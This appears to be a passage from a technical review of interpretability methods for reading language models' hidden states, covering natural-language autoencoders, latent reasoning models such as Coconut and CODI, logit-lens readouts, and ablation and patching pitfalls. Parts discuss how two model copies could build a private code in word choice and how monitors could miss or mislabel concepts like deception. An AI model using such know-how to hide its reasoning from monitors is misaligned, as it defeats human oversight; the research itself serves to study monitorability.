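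These figures are upper limits, and a model may use only a small part of the capacity. To measure how much it needs, researchers can round each weight to the nearest of, say, four levels, run the model on the rounded mixture, and compare the score with the original. They then repeat this with fewer levels until only the top word is left. If the score still hasn't fallen, 15.6 bits per step were enough, and a reader of the top words misses little of what the mixture contributes. If it has fallen, something in the weights mattered. Shuffling the weights tests this more directly, because the list of words stays the same.

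Rounding moves the mixture away from the model's usual inputs, so these tests need the same control as any ablation, a random change of equal size. *The Illusion of Superposition?* compares mixtures with single tokens, which amounts to the most severe rounding, and models without special training pass this test. That result may not hold for models like those of Deng and colleagues, because their training encouraged them to use the weights.

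### Descriptions in English

A natural-language autoencoder replaces the list of words with a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model under study: a verbalizer, which writes a description $z$ of one hidden state, and a reconstructor, which turns $z$ back into a vector $\hat{h}(z)$. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\big].$$

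This formula doesn't require $z$ to be true, or even to be English. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalize the verbalizer for drifting from that style. In early runs without this initial training, some descriptions became garbled even though the reconstructions improved. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states of three Claude models.

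Those figures measure how close the vectors are, not how well Claude would do its tasks if it had to continue from the rebuilt states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report a test of that. Their closest experiment replaced the hidden state at a single token. Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of the hidden state at the line break to mention a mouse, rebuilt the state from the edited description, and substituted it for the original. Haiku 3.5 then consistently ended the line with "mouse", but the replacement had no effect on the rhyme in the larger Opus 4.6. Adding the difference between the states rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions to the original state worked about half the time.

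Descriptions can hold far more information than word lists. They can be almost 500 tokens long, which at 15.6 bits per token would allow 7,800 bits. Fluent English is more predictable, so it carries less. At a loss of 2.5 nats per token, close to what Cancedda measured for LLaMA-2 13B, each token carries about 3.6 bits, and 500 tokens carry about 1,800. This would be enough for the two copies to develop a private code, for example in the choice of synonyms or the order of the paragraphs.

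One way to test for such a code is to paraphrase the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, then rebuilt the hidden states from the altered text. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions from a published autoencoder. The rewriting moved the rebuilt vector by only 2.1% of the distance to the vector for another text's description. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the meaning of the descriptions rather than their exact wording.

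### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a sentence can carry information through its meaning and still be false. They argue that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the right vector, which a false description can supply.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote sensible summaries as starting material for the first, and was told to make every statement false for the second. After the full training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims didn't fit the text. Even in the first, the share of claims that fit the text fell from 21% to 7.6% while the reconstructions improved.

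The last token of the text was the only thing the descriptions usually got right. A third autoencoder, whose starting material covered only that token, explained 67% of the variance. So a score near 70% may mostly reflect knowledge of the current word and be weak evidence about an unspoken "spider". The false claims may also follow a consistent pattern. If a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog", the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap. The paraphrase test can't detect this kind of error, because any good paraphrase would preserve it.

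These autoencoders were small, and Anthropic's is more accurate. For Opus 4.6, the same study found that 64% of its claims about a text's theme are right, but only 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that true claims recur more often at neighboring tokens. Both tendencies are too weak to show whether any single claim is true.

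Denamganaï measured how well the reconstructor can tell a description from an alternative. It picked the right description over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in one false claim, it picked the original 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. But the draft treats the verbalizer's own text as true. Where the original claim was already false, the comparison was between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%.

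More training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked what the descriptions reveal about Qwen3-8B. All their measures improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions mentioned plausible methods for solving math problems less often. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the text vague.

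Their study also has the best evidence that the descriptions contain something useful. Qwen3-8B predicted a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its hidden states than from the essay itself, under almost every wording of the question. The same was true of a blogger's age and a book's period. The hidden states evidently contained more information about these texts than the model could report when asked directly.

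The text is much worse at preserving exact values. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, gave Qwen3-8B unfinished arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =". The descriptions mostly contained common numbers like 5, 10 or 12, whatever the answer was. On problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe predicted the first digit of the answer from the same hidden states with 100% accuracy. Descriptions of word problems often kept the plot but changed the details, so that Alice's apples became Sarah's marbles. A model continuing from such a description would lose the answer it had started to compute, and probably also the numbers it needed to recompute it.

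## Models that reason in hidden states instead of text

Latent reasoning models don't write out their steps, so anyone who can't interpret their hidden states sees only the question and the answer. Researchers have mostly studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI. They have asked whether the model needs the hidden states, whether people can read them by projecting them onto the vocabulary, and whether the model uses what the projection shows.

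### How Coconut and CODI feed states back

Like Soft Thinking, Coconut and CODI skip the choice of a token, but they build the next input from the hidden state instead of from word vectors. If $h_t$ is the final-layer hidden state at position $t$, the next input is

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

In Coconut, $g$ leaves the state unchanged, while in CODI it is a small trained two-layer network. After a fixed number of latent steps, usually six, a marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and the model writes its answer.

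Both designs learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps, and training replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages until none are left. CODI trains one model to do two jobs. As a teacher, it writes the solution and the answer, and as a student, it gives the answer after six latent steps. The loss also includes the distance between the two hidden states just before the answer:

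$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \delta\,\lVert h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{teacher}} \rVert_1.$$

The last term adjusts only the student's state, pushing it toward the state the model would have been in after writing out the solution.

### Does the model need its latent steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both designs on three sets of problems. GSM8k-Aug contains school math problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA contain statements about invented categories, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus", and ask which category someone belongs to. With GPT-2 small as the starting model, the accuracies in percent were:

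| Model | GSM8k-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |

Coconut beats written reasoning by 24 points on ProsQA, where many reasoning paths lead to no answer. Earlier work proposed that such results arise because a latent state can follow several paths at once.

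Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need their latent steps by stopping the reasoning early. They inserted the marker that ends reasoning after zero to five of the six latent steps, then checked when the answer first matched the one the model gave after all six and when it stopped changing. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the latent reasoning models rarely needed any latent steps to reach their final answer, while models that reason in text needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. On the math problems, all the models needed at least some of their steps.

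If Coconut doesn't need its latent steps on ProsQA, its lead over the direct-answer model may come from its training, which included written solutions, while the direct-answer model saw only answers. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each use the same weights to answer directly, reason in text or reason in latent steps. On the two logic sets, Coconut's direct answers were as accurate as its latent ones, and CODI's were within 0.4 points. Most of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning on these tasks thus came from the training.

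Even on math, latent steps changed the accuracy of these multi-mode models only slightly, with effects ranging from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9. The original CODI paper reported a gain of 24.7 points, but it compared separately trained models.

A large drop in accuracy after early stopping doesn't necessarily mean that the latent states contained something important, because the model may be unused to answering without them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of Coconut that took 30% of its training updates from other stages of the curriculum. When they removed all latent steps from the GPT-2 models, ordinary Coconut's math accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, but the variant's rose from 30.8% to 39.1%. The variant may have done better because its training kept including other mixtures of written and latent steps. With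 Llama-3.2-1B as the starting model, removing the latent steps lowered accuracy by 21 points for ordinary Coconut and about two for the variant.

*CALR* (2026) describes four interventions that help separate the effect of the latent states' content from the effect of having a latent phase at all. Researchers can give the model the latent states from another problem, use the same fixed sequence for every problem, replace the states with random vectors of the same length, or delete them. Only the first two preserve the kind of input the model is used to. If a model scores 40% normally, 38% with another problem's states and 5% after deletion, it needs something in those positions, but hardly anything specific to the problem.

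Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which examined models of up to eight billion parameters and concluded that latent vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps. A linear map applied to the latent states predicted the hidden states of a written solution much better than the unchanged latent states did. Small edits chosen to favor the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. But removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7%, and replacing the entire latent sequence with one from another problem changed 2.5%. Replacing written reasoning with that from another problem changed 95%.

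Editing the latent states can change these models' answers, but the answers mostly don't depend on those states. The edits followed directions chosen for their effect on the answer, and finding such directions is weak evidence of what the model normally does with its states.

### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read the latent states only on the math problems, where the models needed them. They used the logit lens, which suits latent states better than an ordinary model's middle layers because latent states come from the final layer.

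In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is $10 \times 3 = 30$, $5 \times 8 = 40$, $30 + 40 = 70$. To find it in the latent states, the search works backward:

1. It starts with the last step and checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens where the model gives its answer. If the model answered correctly, this is automatically true.
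2. It looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens at earlier positions.
3. It then looks for the numbers that produce 30 and 40, which must appear earlier still. If one choice of positions leads nowhere, it goes back and tries another.

The search counts the solution as found only if it locates every step. It ignores plus and multiplication signs because the models rarely represent them in a form the lens can read. In Coconut's states for Carmen's problem, 3 and 10 are near the top of the first list, and 30 is at the top of the second. The fourth list contains 5 and 8, 40 is at the top of the fifth, and 70 appears last.

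Coconut on GPT-2 was similarly readable on many other problems. Among those it answered correctly, the search found the reference solution for 54%. Accepting other valid solutions raised the share to 65%, and also accepting numbers from the question as inputs raised it to 93%. For the other three models, the share was 65% to 71% when numbers from the question were accepted, but only 8% to 17% when they weren't. These models mostly represented the results of steps and not the inputs, which were already in the question.

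The 93% figure therefore covers less than it seems to. In Carmen's problem, only 30 and 40 have to appear in the latent states, because 10, 3, 5 and 8 appear in the question and the answer passes automatically.

To check for chance matches, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions borrowed from other problems with the same number of steps. The search found at least one of the five in 2% to 8% of cases, even with question numbers allowed. The top-ten lists are therefore not long enough to contain almost any solution. But borrowed solutions usually end in a different number, so the search may reject many of them at the answer, before it reaches a latent state. A harder control would use wrong solutions that end in the right answer, such as $20 + 50 = 70$ for the Carmen problem.

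The models also represented a valid solution in 24% to 36% of the problems they got wrong, although a wrong solution was more prominent in those cases. For roughly half of their wrong answers, the correct answer was among the top ten tokens at the answer position, so a number can apparently be in that list without determining the model's output.

### Reading a solution nobody knows in advance

An auditor often won't have a reference solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that builds one from the latent states. It treats the highest-ranked whole number at each latent position as the result of a step, then lists the calculations that could have produced it. The inputs to these calculations can come from the question, earlier results, or other highly ranked numbers at the previous position.

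Several calculations may give the same number, so the method tests them with altered questions. If 30 stands for $10 \times 3$, changing the number of crosswords from 3 to 6 should change the 30 to 60. The method tries three such changes for each candidate step. It then links the confirmed steps into a solution, starting from the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this method to 460 problems in which every number was unique and a single token. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they found a complete solution in 93% of cases if at least one of the three checks had to succeed at each step, 84% if at least two did, and 67% if all three did. When it answered incorrectly, these rates were up to 62 percentage points lower. Coconut's rates were also up to 49 points lower on the larger Llama model than on GPT-2, while CODI's differed by at most eight points between the two models.

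The stricter results are more convincing, because the method keeps trying candidate calculations until one passes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have made an arithmetic mistake on the altered question or solved it in a different order.

These checks provide causal evidence that the question affects the latent state in the expected way, but they don't test whether the latent state affects the answer. A model could display 30 and update it correctly to 60 while computing its answer entirely from the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and don't claim that the models use the solutions they found. They still consider a plausible solution useful, just as written reasoning has helped catch misbehavior even though it isn't always faithful.

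*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports similar readouts from GPT-2 trained with a newer method. In a problem about sheep, the intermediate results 80 and 160 had high probabilities at two of the six latent positions. These are selected examples, and they again leave open whether the model uses the intermediate results.

### The same words without feedback

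Intermediate results decoded from latent reasoning models might appear because of how those models are designed, or they might appear in any model with similar training. Aswal and colleagues tested this with a placeholder model, which is trained in the same stages as Coconut and also gets extra positions before the answer, but fills them with fixed learned vectors instead of feeding its hidden states back.

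They measured the readout rate, the share of latent positions at which the logit lens showed an intermediate result from the reference solution. All figures are percentages on the math problems:

| Model | Readout rate | Accuracy | Accuracy without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, placeholders | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2, Coconut variant | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
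| GPT-2, CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama, placeholders | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama, Coconut | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama, Coconut variant | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama, CODI | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

Of the GPT-2 models, the placeholder model had the highest readout rate and the lowest accuracy. Of the Llama models, the Coconut variant had the highest accuracy and by far the lowest readout rate. Even a GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning had a readout rate of 28.2% when the researchers gave it latent positions, compared with 0.4% for untrained GPT-2.

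The placeholder model's results show that feedback is not the only source of readable numbers, but its numbers may still be part of a real computation. Its layers can do arithmetic at the extra positions, and removing those positions from the Llama version lowered accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%. To find out whether the model uses the numbers, researchers have to change the latent states and check whether the answer changes.

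### Changing the intermediate result

In December 2025, researchers studied a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B and found that, in three-step problems, the third and fifth latent states contain the first two intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite this pattern as what makes their own step checks possible.

In one problem, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The researchers used patching, which means replacing a state with one saved from another run. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the third or fifth state with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result, but fell when the average came from problems with a different result. Replacing the fifth state this way could also produce the answer that followed from the new number, and did so much more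 often than replacing it with a random vector.

They also ran something close to a sufficiency test. They averaged the model's internal states at the question over 50 versions of it with different numbers, which kept the type of problem but obscured the numbers. The model then got almost no answers right. Restoring the original latent states raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged latent states with the right intermediate results worked just as well, while those with the wrong ones didn't help.

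With a floor near zero, the model retains about $20/55$, or 36%, of its performance. Since the averaged states did as well as the originals, the intermediate results seem to account for most of what the latent states contributed. The model apparently gets the rest of its performance from the numbers in the question.

This result doesn't directly test readability, because averaging many states that represent 16 preserves everything they have in common, including any second copy of 16 that the lens can't read. To test the readable copy alone, researchers would have to swap only the component along the token directions for the two numbers, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider" and "ant".

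### Longer chains of steps

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tests CODI on calculations in which every step depends on the one before. The model starts with $s_1 = x_1$ and computes

$$s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50},$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. The researchers trained a small three-layer transformer on this task.

With two steps, the intermediate result $s_2$ was readable at all six latent positions, with an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71. The researchers then changed the input $x_2$, which made the answer wrong, and restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker that opens the latent phase recovered accuracy fully, while restoring it at the first latent position recovered about 80% and at the second about 70%. Restoring later positions had no effect, although $s_2$ was just as readable there.

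The model may not use the later copies, or restoring one of them may not be enough while the earlier positions still contain the wrong value. Restoring several late positions together would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the readout alone can't identify which positions matter.

The model copied the last input, $x_3$, directly from the question to the answer position, bypassing the latent states, and combined it with $s_2$ there. Even a complete reading of the latent states would therefore miss part of the calculation.

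With three steps, both intermediate results were readable, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were. The researchers suggest that the model can take a shortcut because multiplication modulo 50 often discards information. If $x_t = 10$, for example, the 50 possible values of $s_{t-1}$ lead to only five values of $10s_{t-1}$ modulo 50, and much of the earlier history no longer matters. With a prime modulus such as 53, multiplying by anything except zero keeps the values distinct. For prime moduli, accuracy fell and the readable intermediate results largely disappeared.

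Missing steps therefore don't have to mean that the model performed them in an unreadable form. It may have skipped them.

### What remains after subtracting averages

Aswal and colleagues divided latent states in a way that can easily be mistaken for a split into readable and unreadable parts. Let $h_{i,t}$ be the state for problem $i$ at latent step $t$. They write it as

$$h_{i,t} = \mu + (\mu_t - \mu) + (\mu_i - \mu) + r_{i,t},$$

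where $\mu$ is the average of all states, $\mu_t$ the average over problems at step $t$, and $\mu_i$ the average over steps in problem $i$. The residual component $r_{i,t}$ is whatever these averages leave out.

The average over problems captures what second latent states generally have in common, and the average over steps captures what all the states in Carmen's problem share. The 30 that appears at the second step of this problem would mostly be in the residual component. The residual component can therefore contain the most readable part of the state, unlike what remains after subtracting a lens's words.

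Aswal and colleagues deleted one component at a time, then kept only one at a time. In the GPT-2 models with feedback, deleting the residual component lowered math accuracy the most, while keeping only that component had little effect. Deleting the step average $\mu_t - \mu$ lowered accuracy the least. In the Llama models, deleting or isolating any component lowered accuracy. These results indicate that the GPT-2 models rely mainly on information specific to a problem and a step, but they don't show whether that information can be put into words.

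Adding random noise as a control hardly changed accuracy, but the researchers matched the noise to the length of the step component. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, the step component accounts for 5.6% of the variance and the residual component for about 48%, so the noise was only about a third as long as the residual component, whose deletion did the most damage.

Another of their experiments had a better control. They deleted the directions in which small changes to a latent state most affect the loss. For Coconut on GPT-2, these were on average 127 of 768 directions, and deleting them lowered math accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. The two deletions also remove similar amounts of the state, since the sensitive directions contain about 14% of its squared length and random ones would contain about 17%.

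A drop in accuracy after deleting part of a hidden state doesn't establish that the model needs the deleted content, because a damaged state can lower accuracy more than having no state at all. The Coconut variant's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 9.9% when the researchers deleted the sensitive directions, but rose to 39.1% when they removed the latent steps altogether.

The sensitive directions are also unlabeled. Aswal and colleagues suggest checking whether a few words from the Jacobian lens can describe them, which would test whether the influential part of a latent state is also readable.

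### Several paths at once

The claim that Coconut follows several paths at once also came from readouts. On ProsQA, its inventors found that the first latent state gave some probability to several categories and that later states concentrated it on fewer. They compared this to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a tree one level at a time.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked which category had the highest probability at the first latent state, which the original analysis had not done, and found that it was usually the model's final answer. The narrowing probabilities are therefore at least as consistent with a model that has already settled on an answer as with one that is still searching.

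Aswal and colleagues found the same search-like pattern in the placeholder model. After four latent steps, Coconut ranked the correct branch first in 92.9% of cases and the placeholder model in 97.3%. When they ran Coconut on a different question but restored its latent states from the original run, its output hardly moved back toward the original answer. Restoring the states at the question instead moved it most of the way back.

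There is some evidence that latent states can follow several reasoning paths at once. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found parallel search in models trained for latent reasoning from scratch, but not in models that started from ordinary language models. Earlier theoretical work described how such a search could work, with each latent state being an average of the vectors for all the categories reachable so far. It is unclear whether parallel search extends beyond very small models.

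### Huginn and the effect of written solutions

Unlike Coconut and CODI, Huginn repeatedly sends the hidden state through the same group of layers before writing each token, without adding positions for latent steps. Its design is closer than theirs to what Kahn described for part of GPT-6 Astra.

Readouts from Huginn are harder to interpret because they give different words at different blocks of layers inside the loop. A number can seem to appear and disappear within a single round even if the model retains it throughout. Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarize a 2025 study that found evidence against both a step-by-step process resembling written reasoning and a gradual refinement of the answer. Vocabulary projection also became less meaningful as the number of rounds increased.

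Training may explain part of the difference. Coconut's latent steps replace written ones, and CODI learns to reach the state that a written solution would produce. Both methods encourage a model to represent 30 as the number 30. Huginn learned to use its loop during general pretraining, where the rounds did not replace written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may come from training on written solutions and may not hold for models that learn latent reasoning in other ways.

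The small size of most of the models tested is another reason for caution. Most of these experiments trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, or a Llama model with about 1.2 billion, on one narrow task at a time. Huginn differs from Coconut and CODI in size, design and training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Researchers could test the effect of training by training the same latent reasoning model twice, once with written solutions and once with answers alone, and repeating the searches and patching experiments on both.

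## What retained performance does and does not show

The table lists the four possible outcomes of an ablation, assuming that random pieces of the same size gave a clearly different score.

| Part removed | Performance | Strongest conclusion | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | Kept | The readable part is enough for this task, by this measure, on inputs like these | The readable part carries more than its words convey; the replacement value helped; the score missed the damage |
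| Remainder | Lost | This model can't do the task from this readable part alone | The lens left readable content in the remainder; the deletion disrupted the attention sink; the model had never met such states |
| Readable part | Kept | The model can do the task without these directions | The remainder holds a second copy; later layers made up for the loss (self-repair); the deletion missed part of the concept |
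| Readable part | Lost | Something in these directions matters for the task | The deletion disturbed the model more than the control did; the directions do something other than what their words suggest |

A damaged model rarely gets hundreds of answers right by accident, so when performance survives, the main doubt is about what the result means.

If a model performs as well without the readable part, it doesn't need that part, but it may still use it when it is there. Similarly, Aswal and colleagues found that their Coconut variant did better at math without its latent steps, but that its latent states still influenced its answers. When they ran the model on a different problem and restored all the latent states from the original one, its output moved back toward the original answer, more than when they restored the states at the question.

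### When performance survives without the remainder

People who want to monitor models hope for high retained performance. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 1,000 questions about animals' legs, and still gets 88% right after researchers replace everything except the readable part of the hidden state, in all the middle layers, with an average over ordinary text. If guessing gives 20%, the model keeps 68 of its 70 percentage points above guessing, so the retained performance is 97%. Suppose also that the model does little better than guessing when the researchers instead keep random pieces of the hidden state that are as large as the readable part. They can then conclude that the readable part is enough for questions like these, as measured by accuracy.

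That conclusion may not extend to a question about a spider that has lost two legs. To answer "6", the model has to combine the animal with a detail from the text, and the readable part might contain "spider" while the remainder contains the detail. If all 1,000 questions were about uninjured animals, the test could not detect this.

A test can also miss rare behavior on inputs of the same kind. If the ablated model agrees with the original on all of $n$ randomly chosen prompts, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 prompts, this is 0.1%. A behavior that occurs on one prompt in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in such a test. This is a serious limitation because auditors often worry most about behavior that a model shows only under unusual conditions.

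The result also does not show how the original model produces its answers. The model can produce the answer from the readable part, but it may normally use a second copy of "spider" in the remainder.

### The right direction with the wrong word

A direction can contain exactly the information a task requires even if the lens assigns it a word that describes it wrongly. Suppose one direction in a model, $u$, records how many limbs an animal has. The hidden state has a component of +1 along $u$ for eight limbs and −1 for six, and everything else about the animal lies in other directions. In the text used to fit the lens, nearly all the eight-limbed animals were spiders and nearly all the six-limbed ones were ants. Moving the hidden state slightly along $u$ therefore mainly raises the probability of "spider", so the lens assigns that word to $u$ and "ant" to the opposite direction.

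The researchers ask 200 questions about the legs of spiders and ants. With only the component along $u$, the model answers all of them correctly. When they swap "spider" for "ant", the answer changes from 8 to 6. The direction is sufficient for the task and the model uses it, but it doesn't represent a spider. Other tests would have revealed this:

| Test | If $u$ means "spider" | If $u$ means "eight limbs" |
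|---|---|---|
| Swap "spider" into a question about an ant's legs | The answer becomes 8 | The answer becomes 8 |
| Swap "spider" into a question about what an ant builds | The answer becomes "web" | The answer stays "nest" |
| Read the hidden state for an octopus | "spider" is absent | "spider" is present |

Only the second and third tests distinguish the two meanings. Swapping "France" for "China" in Claude gave better evidence than a leg test alone, because it changed the answers about a country's capital, language and continent.

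For leg questions, the wrong word does little harm. A wrong word would matter more if a monitor looked for "deceive" and the direction associated with that word tracked any mention of secrets. Whole sentences can have the same problem, as with the text autoencoder that rebuilt hidden states fairly well from descriptions that were almost entirely false.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching can change a model's answer in the expected way even if the model never uses the patched direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden numbers and one output $y$:

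$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. The third number passes the input to the output, while the first also contains the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would strongly affect the output if it were not zero for every input.

Suppose researchers run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the hidden state from a run with $x = 5$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, scaled to length 1. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if they had changed the input to 5. But $h_3$ is still 1, and no input could have made $h_2$ equal to 2. The patch took the difference between the runs from $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and used it to activate $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway, and they call the apparent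 success an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with sentences about Mary and John. They patched between sentences that mention the names in opposite orders, to make the model prefer the wrong name. They found the directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. In the table, a margin loss above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

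| What they patched in layer 8 | Loss of the right name's margin | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole feed-forward activation slightly helped the model, but patching one direction in it removed almost half the margin. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output. The block converts 3,072 internal numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The learned direction in the hidden state passed a comparable check, with a margin loss of 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching hidden states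 is less prone to the illusion, which is a reason for more confidence in methods that use lens directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that such effects reflect how a network spreads information across its numbers and shouldn't be called illusions. They also argue that the check would reject genuine directions. In the small network, $h_3$ is the number that passes the input on, so its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect.

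However, that 20% depends on using a shortened direction. If we scale $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expected the rescaling to make the effect even smaller. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also gives 5 after the same treatment. Because this network has only one output, only one direction affects it, so the check can't distinguish between any two directions. The GPT-2 results are more informative.

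Wu and colleagues object to those results too. They regard 4.2% wrong names as a failure to find anything, and point out that the margin can halve without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half the margin matters. GPT-2 was also not close to a tie. It normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and roughly 6 times after the patch. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce one particular answer.

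Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* when part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, the effects add up exactly. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ changes the output by +4 along $(1, 1, 0)$, −4 along $(1, -1, 0)$ and +4 along $(0, 0, 1)$, which adds up to the +4 from patching the whole state.

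A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will select directions that the rest of the state normally counteracts. Tanyel and Ayvaz used such an objective to train a direction in the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews. Patching along that direction changed the output three times as much as patching the whole state. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of patching the whole state.

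The dispute is partly about the researchers' goal. A dormant pathway is as good as any other for controlling the output, but it can't explain the model's ordinary answers because no input activates it. Makelov and colleagues therefore have the better argument if the goal is to learn how the model normally works. The logit and Jacobian lenses provide directions that aren't trained on the effect of a swap, so they avoid this source of inflation. But researchers can amplify a swap until it has a larger effect than the model's own states would, so they should report the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of the swap.

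### Why the readout has to be restricted

The lenses are simple maps from hidden states to words, and a more flexible map might find more. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that success with an unrestricted map gives no information about how a network works.

They study tests that compare a network with a proposed algorithm, such as "identify the animal, then look up its legs". Researchers look for a reversible map that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate results. They exchange those coordinates between two runs, convert the state back and check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The theorem says that for any network and any algorithm for the task, some map passes this test perfectly if five conditions hold:

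- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- Researchers can assign parts of the network to the algorithm's steps in an order that fits both.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. The theorem is less surprising if we think of the map as a lookup table. Each input has its own hidden state, so the map can be used to look up the intermediate result the algorithm would produce for that input. After the exchange, it can supply a hidden state that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, so the same network would fit an algorithm with an absurd intermediate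 step as well as one that goes through "spider".

The maps succeeded even when the network couldn't do the task. In experiments where Pythia models had to choose between two names, small reversible neural networks used as maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. The maps also worked, though less well, on the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn the task.

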